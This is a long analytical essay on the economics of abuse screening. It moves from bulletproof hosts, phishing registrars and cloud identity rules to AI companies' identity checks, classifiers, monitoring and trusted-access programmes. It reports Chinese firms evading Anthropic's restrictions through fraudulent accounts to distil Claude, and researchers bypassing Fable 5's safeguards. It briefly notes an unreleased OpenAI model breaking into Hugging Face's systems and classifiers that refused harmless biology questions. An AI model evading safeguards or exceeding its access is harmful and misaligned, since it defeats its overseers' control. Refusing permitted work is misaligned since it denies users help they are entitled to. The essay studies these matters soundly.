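"Bulletproof" hosts knowingly rent servers to criminals and help them stay online. People assumed this was very profitable until police in the Netherlands and Thailand shut down MaxiDed, one of the largest such hosts, in May 2018 and seized its records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed its orders, prices and payments back to 2011.

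MaxiDed, which owned no network, ran an online shop where 14 outside merchants offered servers they rented from ordinary hosting companies. Many listings stated which abuses the merchant would tolerate, such as spam tools, counterfeit pharmacies or scanning other people's computers. MaxiDed found the customers, handled their payments and kept 20% of each sale.

Customers did not pay much extra for hosting that allowed abuse. The median price of a dedicated server was $146 a month if the listing allowed abuse, 54% more than the $95 for listings that did not. For a virtual server, which shares a machine with others, the prices were $35 and $25. Only the riskiest listings cost much more, at a median of $174 compared with $50 for all listings that did not allow abuse.

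MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years. After paying merchants and suppliers, it had about $280,000 left, or roughly $38,000 a year, to cover staff, offices and equipment. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. Only about 20% of the listings that allowed abuse ever sold, so supply did not limit the business.

However, MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. It made almost $4.4 million between 2013 and 2018, and it used about $400,000 worth of MaxiDed's servers without paying. MaxiDed stayed open despite losing money in its last two years, so higher hosting costs alone might not have closed it. Its thin profits may also not be typical, because other hosting companies may have charged more.

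The ordinary hosts that owned the servers did little to stop the abuse. MaxiDed's merchants used 394 of these hosts, so each saw only a small part of the abuse. The hosts shut down between 15% and 23% of the servers before the rental period ended, depending on the type of abuse allowed. Customers paid in advance and got no refund, but they limited their losses by renting for short periods. On the riskiest servers, the median rental was 31 days. Of these rentals, 19% ended early, and the affected customers lost a median of six days. At the median price, that is an average loss of about $7 per rental.

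Noroozian and colleagues found few places where outsiders could have disrupted MaxiDed's supply. Fifteen hosts supplied half of the servers that allowed abuse, but the merchants could have moved to hundreds of others. Two merchants supplied most of the listings and would have been better targets, but outsiders could not easily have identified them. Blocklists also missed most of the business. In 2017, MaxiDed's customers used 906 internet addresses, and the Spamhaus list the researchers checked included 40 of them.

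### Cheap domain names and phishing

Criminals need a steady supply of new domain names because blocklists and abuse desks soon make the old ones useless. They buy the names from retailers called registrars. Each ending, such as ".com" or ".dk", has a registry that runs it and sets the basic price and rules.

Registrars often sell the first year cheaply and earn their money when customers renew at full price. A phisher has no reason to renew, so a fraudulent sale may bring the registrar very little. But a check slow enough to catch phishers could also put off honest customers who would have renewed for years. Registrars have almost nothing to spend on checks for the cheapest names, since a $14.04 manual review would cost seven times as much as a $2 name.

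In *INFERMAL*, a study funded by ICANN, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) investigated why phishers favour some registrars and domain endings. They collected phishing reports from August 2023 to January 2024 and removed hacked websites as best they could. This left about 28,000 names that criminals had registered themselves, and 20 registrars had sold 84% of them. The researchers had prices and other details for 14,474 of the names. Phishers paid an average of $4.71 per name and honest customers $8.62, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025).

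The researchers also went through the registrars' ordering process. Of the 31 that had sold these phishing names, 26 sent an email to confirm the customer's address, but only six checked that a phone number worked. Two registrars blocked names such as "facebook-login-page" from the shopping basket. Another registrar's automated assistant suggested that a version of that name would suit "a secure and official login page for Facebook users."

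A statistical model then estimated how the number of phishing domains for each combination of registrar and domain ending varied with what the registrar offered, holding the model's other features constant.

| Feature | Associated difference in phishing names |
|---|---|
| Price lower by $1 | 6.6% more |
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Software access for opening accounts or buying names automatically | 401% more |
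| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |

The 49% figure is for discounts, although the study's abstract attributes it to registration fees. ICANN's summary also links bulk registration to abuse, but the model does not test this directly. The model's only measure of bulk service was how many names a customer could search for at once, and registrars that allowed larger searches had slightly fewer phishing names.

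None of these figures shows what would happen if a registrar changed its policy. The model does not adjust for how many names each registrar sells in total, so any feature common among large registrars will appear to attract phishers. In the model, free security certificates are also associated with 81% fewer phishing names, although most phishing sites use such certificates. That result probably reflects other differences between registrars.

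A second model is more informative because it compares the phishing names with about 15,400 honest ones. Only discounts and restrictions clearly distinguished the two groups. Each extra dollar of discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by 19%. Automatic purchasing, free hosting, and email or phone checks made no clear difference, so they may attract or deter honest customers about as much as phishers.

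The two models suggest that restrictions reduce honest registrations too, although ICANN concludes that identity checks and similar measures did not seem to put off honest customers. In the models, restrictions cut phishing names by 63% but lower the odds of a name being malicious by only 19%. If both estimates are right, honest registrations must fall by about 54%. This is partly because "restrictions" covers 14 different conditions, including living in a certain country or belonging to a certain profession, which exclude many honest customers. The 63% is therefore not an estimate of what identity checks alone would achieve.

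Fast removal did not seem to deter phishers either. How long phishing names stayed online at a registrar had almost no relationship with how many names phishers bought there. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that phishers can steal enough in a short time to cover the price of a name. An abuse desk that acts within an hour protects later victims, but it may not make phishers go elsewhere. The researchers also reported 768 phishing names to registrars, and these stayed online for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for names they did not report. Many registrars probably already received the same blocklist data.

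### China's identity rule

In December 2009, the registry for China's ".cn" names began requiring a paper application with a copy of the customer's identification, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. Names ending in .cn had been cheap and easy to register, and they appeared in a large share of spam. By February 2010, fewer spam messages contained them and Russian ".ru" names were taking their place, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spammers move from China to Russia* (2010). In August 2010, a third of the unique domain names that the security company M86 saw in spam ended in .ru.

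*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) examined the change using registration records and collections of spam. According to Nosyk and colleagues' summary, spammers switched to other domain endings after the registry tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Because both changed, nobody can say how much of the effect came from the identity check. The price rise alone might have been enough, since the bill for 1,000 names would have risen from about $150 to $10,000.

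The identity-check rule worked for the Chinese registry, but much of the spam moved to other domain endings. Moving may still have inconvenienced spammers or raised their expenses, since they had chosen .cn for its price and convenience. The benefit to China does not seem to have lasted. ICANN notes that .cn still requires identity checks but is among the most abused endings, while Denmark's .dk also requires them and has little abuse. A registry can demand documents without checking them well, and criminals can use stolen ones.

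### The American plan for cloud companies

The US government has tried to introduce identity checks for cloud computing. Foreign hackers often rent American servers, sometimes through resellers, and abandon them before investigators can identify the renters. In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities.

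Commerce's proposal, published in January 2024, would require cloud companies to collect details such as a customer's name, address, payment method and IP address, and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would have to ask every customer for enough information to tell who was foreign. Commerce could exempt a company that ran a good enough programme to detect and deter abuse, so such a programme could partly replace identity checks. The proposal would also require reports on foreign customers who trained powerful AI models, a requirement that President Biden had added in a 2023 order.

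Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost of collecting and checking so much information, particularly for small accounts that customers open in minutes. They also argued that foreign customers would move to foreign competitors, and that serious hackers would use stolen identities or front companies. The Chinese rule gives some support to the fear that customers would move, although the ones who moved in that case were spammers. MaxiDed's records suggest that the rule's checks on resellers might have exposed the two merchants who supplied most of its listings, but those merchants could have turned to hosts outside the United States.

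The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The 2021 order stayed in effect, but American cloud companies still mostly decide for themselves how closely to check a customer before a sale. They already have a strong reason to check, because they bear the loss when a customer pays with a stolen card. That encourages them to verify that the payment is good, but a well-funded hacker can easily pass that check.

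## What do AI companies check, and what do they gain by it?

Like cloud companies, AI companies have a reason to check that a payment is good, whatever they think about misuse. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have added checks that go well beyond payment. Some mainly protect the public, while others mainly protect the companies' business.

### Identity checks

Neither company asks every user for identification. OpenAI started with organisations that build software on its models. In April 2025 it began asking them for a government-issued ID before they could use some advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). It can now also ask a business for its registration number and official documents. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that one person can verify only one account or organisation,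 and that applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to photograph a passport or similar ID. They may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks help the company prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. A contractor holds the images, but TechRadar reported that some users still worried about what would happen to their data.

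Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* expected OpenAI's check to keep out developers from hostile countries and to tie each developer to a single client. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check verified organisations, not individual users. OpenAI may therefore know who holds an account but not who is using it. Business customers can partly close this gap themselves. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets them set access permissions, and Google offers administrators similar controls for its Gemini app.

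### Country limits and the copying case

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of evading these restrictions and holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service.

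MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

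Fortune (2026) reported all this as an allegation. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. Anthropic campaigns for limits on chip exports to China and used the case to argue for them.

The company's next steps were consistent with believing it had a real problem. It tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the fraudsters had exploited most. It also built classifiers to detect distillation and began sharing technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers. Participants in EBRC's workshops set aside such sharing for DNA companies, but AI companies did some of it when they were the victims.

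When a competitor copies a model, the company that paid to build it bears much of the loss, so it has a reason to pay for checks even if nobody else cares. This is the main economic difference from screening for weapons, where most of the harm falls on strangers.

Checks against copying don't necessarily stop other kinds of misuse. The copiers averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so they needed many accounts. If a stricter identity check added $100 to the cost of each false account, 24,000 of them would cost an extra $2.4 million, while someone who wanted help with a poison might need only one account and pay an extra $100.

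Checks against copying may still benefit people outside AI companies. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that dangerous abilities could therefore spread without those protections. The copying campaigns it describes targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, not biology, but coding skill is also useful to hackers.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

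In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most capable class, Mythos, that the general public could use. Classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag something, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus range usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the areas that can trigger a switch: hacking techniques, much of the biology that has both helpful and harmful uses, distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI.

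Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's business. Blocking work on advanced AI also hinders competitors, whatever Anthropic's reason. Anthropic charges customers for some requests that it refuses before the model has written anything, which it says makes coordinated attacks on its safeguards harder. It does not charge for hacking requests flagged at that stage, because its classifiers make more mistakes with them.

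The biology classifier mostly protects outsiders. When Fable 5 launched, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, which Anthropic knew would frustrate people with harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biologists.

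Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Using the crude classifier therefore let it start selling sooner, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models. A company benefits from earlier sales even if no attacker ever tries to use its model, but only if it would otherwise have waited. A company willing to release the model without safeguards could have sold it just as soon, without inconveniencing biologists.

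The safeguards make little difference to customers who stay away from the blocked areas. Fable 5.2, released in November, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users can get. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

### Monitoring accounts

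A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss misuse spread over many, so companies also look for patterns across accounts. In 2025, an Anthropic executive told TIME that the company removed users who consistently tried to get around its safeguards (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

Monitoring of this kind requires the AI company to keep records, and many businesses don't want an outside company to hold their data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of business customers. Many of these customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. If a bank lets another company hold its data, it may have to tell all its customers and change its contracts.

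Anthropic redesigned the system with more than 100 customers and announced the result in September 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business can keep the records in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse. Any warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to see the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 without any stored records.

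The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. The two competitors made much the same concession, which suggests that large customers have power over how AI companies monitor them. Anthropic kept its automated monitoring but stopped having its own staff review these customers. This makes sense for a bank that wants to catch a criminal using a stolen password, because the bank is one of the victims. It would work less well if the customer itself were misusing the model, since the customer would receive the warning.

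### Trusted access

Many cybersecurity defenders found that the leading AI models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Companies use trusted access to reduce these refusals for such customers. In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after vetting them by hand, including checking how well they protected information.

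OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check, and soon added higher tiers for people who could show they worked in security, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a range of security products. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. They need a paid plan, a government ID and a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. Only approved organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI warns that a purchase alone does not guarantee access.

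The two tiers differ greatly in how much they help with the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how its models handled requests for advanced hacking tasks, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Showing a passport therefore gets an individual more help with everyday defence, but very little of what an attacker would most want. Blue users are also subject to the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer and more capable model.

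Vetting can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks on individuals, so it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

Anthropic restricted access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They received up to $100 million of free usage to find and fix flaws. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations, and in October it opened a three-tier programme that security teams can apply to join. A separate programme gives vetted life scientists models with looser biology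 safeguards.

Much of the benefit of these programmes goes to outsiders. When a browser company fixes a flaw that Mythos found, everyone who uses the browser is safer. The AI companies gain too, because they keep specialist customers who might otherwise leave. They can also sell through other security firms. OpenAI, for example, lets approved partners build its restricted models into their own products and services.

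A restricted release can also work as advertising, since it suggests to customers that the model is unusually powerful. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, notes that some people saw the Mythos release as a publicity stunt. Anthropic probably wasn't mainly trying to sell scarce access at a high price, though, because it later charged much less. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent and $125 per million that the model wrote. By November, Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less, and more customers could apply for it.

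| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Organisations, from April 2025 | Some users, from April 2026 | Fewer false accounts in bulk |
| Country limits | ID from supported countries only (April 2025) | No sales to China or to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad (as of February 2026) | Copying becomes harder |
| Classifiers | Screening of hacking requests on GPT-5.6 Sol (as of August 2026) | Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model (June 2026); narrower biology block (August 2026) | Earlier release of strong models; protection from copying |
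| Account monitoring | New data policy for businesses (August 2026) | 30-day records (June 2026); customer-held records announced September 2026 | Early warning of stolen accounts and copying |
| Trusted access | Trusted Access for Cyber (February 2026); Blue and Red tiers (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026); three-tier security programme (October 2026) | Specialist customers and sales through partners |

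### Which checks would survive without public pressure?

AI companies would probably keep their checks against payment fraud and copying even if politicians, journalists and campaigners lost interest in AI misuse, because the companies themselves are the victims. They would probably also keep monitoring for stolen passwords, because business customers want it. Country limits might not last. They make copying harder but also turn away honest customers, so a company that cared only about profit might drop them if it found another way to stop copiers.

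Blocks on hacking requests have some commercial value because banks and cloud companies are among both AI companies' best customers and hackers' favourite targets. A company would probably keep blocking the most blatant requests to avoid a scandal. It might narrow its other blocks until specialists stopped complaining. Trusted access would then shrink too, because customers would need special permission for fewer requests.

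The biology classifiers look the most vulnerable, because they annoy paying customers and nearly all the people they protect are strangers. Yet Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests on Fable 5 when no federal statute required it to. Its managers may have thought it was right, as some early DNA screeners may have. They may also have feared for the company, since the leading AI companies have far more to lose than a typical DNA provider. But these companies also answer far more requests than a DNA company fills orders, so the expected loss per request could still be tiny. As with the DNA companies, nobody has managed to separate these motives.

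### The summer of 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

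Anthropic later said the government had acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions after weeks of negotiations, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" that the government had approved. OpenAI said in June that it would limit new models to trusted partners to comply with government requests.

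In July, CNBC cited two unnamed sources as saying that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of partners would need explicit government approval from then on. A White House official denied the report, saying that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* finds the denial hard to reconcile with the June shutdown. Anthropic's own announcements that August show that the government was at least involved. Anthropic said it was setting up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists "in partnership with the US government", and SecurityWeek reported that it was working with government partners to widen access for organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

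The shutdown showed that weak screening can cost an AI company money even without an attack. In the DNA example, the company lost money only if an attack happened and investigators traced it, but Anthropic lost its newest products for weeks because someone demonstrated a flaw. Suppose a model earns $5 million a day in profit, so a three-week shutdown would cost $105 million. Spending $2 million on a better classifier would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a shutdown by 2 percentage points.

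Identity checks also became more valuable, because a company that knew its customers' nationalities could have continued serving Americans in June and kept much of its revenue.

But companies could not tell from the shutdown how much screening would be enough. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which states publicly when regulators may examine a model. An executive order in June invited American companies to show the government certain models before anyone else, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified. RUSI warns that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone. It adds that being a trusted partner of the US government can help a company win contracts. A company in that position may gain more from good relations with officials than from a better classifier.

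The incentives for outside testing also got worse. Anthropic pays people who find serious ways around its safeguards so that it can fix the flaws. If a reported flaw can lead the government to shut down a product, a company has more reason to keep testers away or to make them promise not to disclose what they find.

Foreign customers learned that they could lose a model overnight through no fault of their own. RUSI expects this to encourage other countries to build their own models or to use open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic had accused of copying Claude, released a model that matched or beat Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

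## Can an AI company keep its checks when competitors have none?

An AI company that pays for checks has to compete with companies that don't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that the company's biology classifiers cut its profit margins, since they make up close to 5% of running costs for some models. Only some other companies use classifiers, and nothing requires any company to keep them. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its checks even though all of them would be better off if all kept them.

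### A game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies each spend $100 million a year running their models and would each make $30 million in profit without checks. Checks cost each company $5 million. A company that drops its checks while its competitor keeps them can cut prices and take business worth $2 million in profit from the competitor. But misuse of either company's models could cause a scandal that drives customers away from both. If one company's would-be attackers succeed, they add $4 million to each company's expected loss.

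The table gives company A's profit in millions of dollars. Company B faces the same choices.

| Who has checks | If refused attackers give up | If refused attackers go to a company without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | 25 |
| Only B | 28 | 24 |
| Only A | 19 | 15 |
| Neither | 22 | 22 |

If refused attackers give up, A and B each gain $3 million by dropping their checks, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them, and each makes $22 million instead of $25 million.

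Company A would be better off keeping its checks if they cost less than $2 million, or if its expected loss from supplying attackers were more than $7 million. Buyers who value safety could also change the result if their purchases shifted more than $3 million of profit from a company without checks to one with them.

If refused attackers go to whichever company has no checks, neither company wants to be the first to drop its checks. The first to do so would attract the other's attackers as well as its own, and would make $24 million instead of $25 million. But once B has dropped its checks, A's checks prevent nothing, and A is better off dropping them too. As with the airlines that inspected baggage, it is stable for both companies to keep their checks and also stable for both to drop them. A company in this position has good reason to promise to keep its checks for as long as its competitors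 do.

Amodei also calls the problem an externality, which can have a different solution. If each group of attackers added only $1 million to the expected loss, the companies would make $28 million each without checks and $25 million each with them. Neither company would then want an agreement to keep checks, and only outside pressure would help, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards in November 2026. Amodei thinks voluntary standards may help but governments may have to act, and by June he was asking for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

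### What the companies' policies allow

The leading companies' safety policies already cover the case of a careless competitor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out.

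These conditions restrain OpenAI least when the competitor has no safeguards, because almost any check is more protective than none. If the competitor's model already gives attackers the same help, OpenAI could also use the weakest-link argument that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses similar reasoning with fewer conditions. When Google decides whether a release is safe enough, it can consider the abilities and protections of other public models. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, the risk its own release adds "is likely low". The passage does not require Google to disclose that it relied on this reasoning.

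The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a comparable clause in a footnote. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

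Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if a model's abilities got too far ahead of safety work. Semafor reports that an executive defended the change by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes keeping its classifiers against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as the first ones it used.

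Anthropic also added commitments that depend on competitors behaving well. It will try to match a competitor's better protection if doing so costs no more than it cost the competitor. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will delay its models until they are at least as safe. In the game with two stable outcomes, such promises help keep companies in the better one.

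Anthropic can change any of this. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

No company is known to have used one of these clauses to relax its safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, but Google might not, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence about Google.

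### What companies have done under pressure

Anthropic's clearest retreat was from a promise about the future. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy, points out that the company did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic narrowed its biology block in August 2026 because it frustrated harmless users, not because a competitor had no block. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025 and moved it to other company rules, but it did not cite competitors as the reason.

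Both companies have also added safety measures that take time or computing power. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing at about 20%, several times what Anthropic's classifiers add. This monitoring seems to cover OpenAI's own development work, where another breach would hurt OpenAI itself, so it is weak evidence that the company would do as much to protect strangers.

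OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is more relevant to customers. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model its highest danger rating for hacking for the first time and required stronger safeguards for its release.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing means losing sales, which a company concerned only with short-term profit would avoid. The pause is too recent to show whether Anthropic can maintain it while competitors release new models.

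Cheaper competitors may put less pressure on checks than the game suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one. If classifiers make up 5% of running costs, dropping them would close at most about an eighth of that difference. But cheaper competitors can also make the same checks harder to afford. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes fears that capable open models will destroy the leading companies' margins. If the invented company's profit fell from $30 million to $10 million, its $5 million of checks would take half of that.

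### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or add checks to them. Users can also retrain a model not to refuse requests. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Some screening is still possible after release, because many people use these models through companies that run them on their own servers. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The company could check customers and requests much as Anthropic does, but an attacker could avoid those checks by renting an ordinary server and running the model themselves.

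Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what researchers measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days earlier closed models had reached the same scores. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry compared models' hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

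| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that it scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Anyone could therefore download roughly the hacking skill that only closed models had in the spring. These estimates do not measure help with biological weapons, where the gap between open and closed models could be longer or shorter.

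### What a few months are worth

If open models keep catching up, checks on the strongest closed models can delay attackers but not stop them permanently. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do in that time.

Suppose a new model lets hackers do $100 million of damage a month until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. The defenders need ten months with the same model to fix them. If everyone gets the model at once, the hackers do $1 billion of damage. If checks keep the model from hackers for six months while the defenders work, the hackers have only four months and do $400 million of damage. A three-month delay would leave them seven months, enough to do $700 million. If the defenders don't start until the hackers have the model, the delay only postpones the full $1 billion of damage.

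Trusted access programmes try to give defenders this head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" and urges governments to help defenders fix weaknesses before hacking abilities spread. It lists decades-old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. A few months may be enough to fix a browser flaw but not to replace a hospital's old computers.

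Delay probably helps less in biology. Amodei points out that a pathogen spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach large numbers of people very quickly. He has more hope that defence can keep up in computer security. Governments could use the time to make DNA companies screen, but the US purchasing condition doesn't take full effect until October 2027. That is ten months after Raschka's estimate, a period more than three times as long as the 93-day gap.

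### Does misuse move, or does good practice spread?

The availability of open-weight models supports the claim that screening only sends misuse elsewhere, except for tasks that only the best closed models can do. The claim also assumes that dangerous users look for the least careful supplier, and some evidently don't. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts that used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). These users had chosen a company with unusually strict biology checks when they could have downloaded a model without any. They may have downloaded one after Anthropic blocked them, but by then the company had had a chance to notice them and warn others.

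In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good practice can spread too. He describes asking new employees who had turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that the companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, though he accepts that competition can also drive standards down. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the company benefits from a responsible image. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who calls Anthropic "a frustrating company", agrees that it has sometimes made substantial sacrifices to do good things.

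There is written evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with one. OpenAI notes in its framework that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy influenced how it chooses which dangers to track.

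But publishing a policy costs far less than running a classifier, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme showed that companies can adopt a code without polluting less. Some of the later policies may also owe more to regulators than to Anthropic's example. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

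METR's list included no Chinese developer, although Chinese companies make GLM and Kimi. The pressures Amodei describes come from job candidates, customers and journalists, so they are probably strongest among American companies that compete for the same staff and customers. A Chinese company that lets anyone download its models has much less reason to copy Anthropic's checks.

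## Who is liable when a provider supplies an attacker?

A company that ignores job candidates, customers and journalists may still respond to a lawsuit. If courts made providers pay for all the harm attackers did with their products, including harm to strangers, screening would save the invented DNA company $100 per order instead of 5 cents. But victims would first have to win their case, and the company would have to be able to pay.

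### What a victim has to prove

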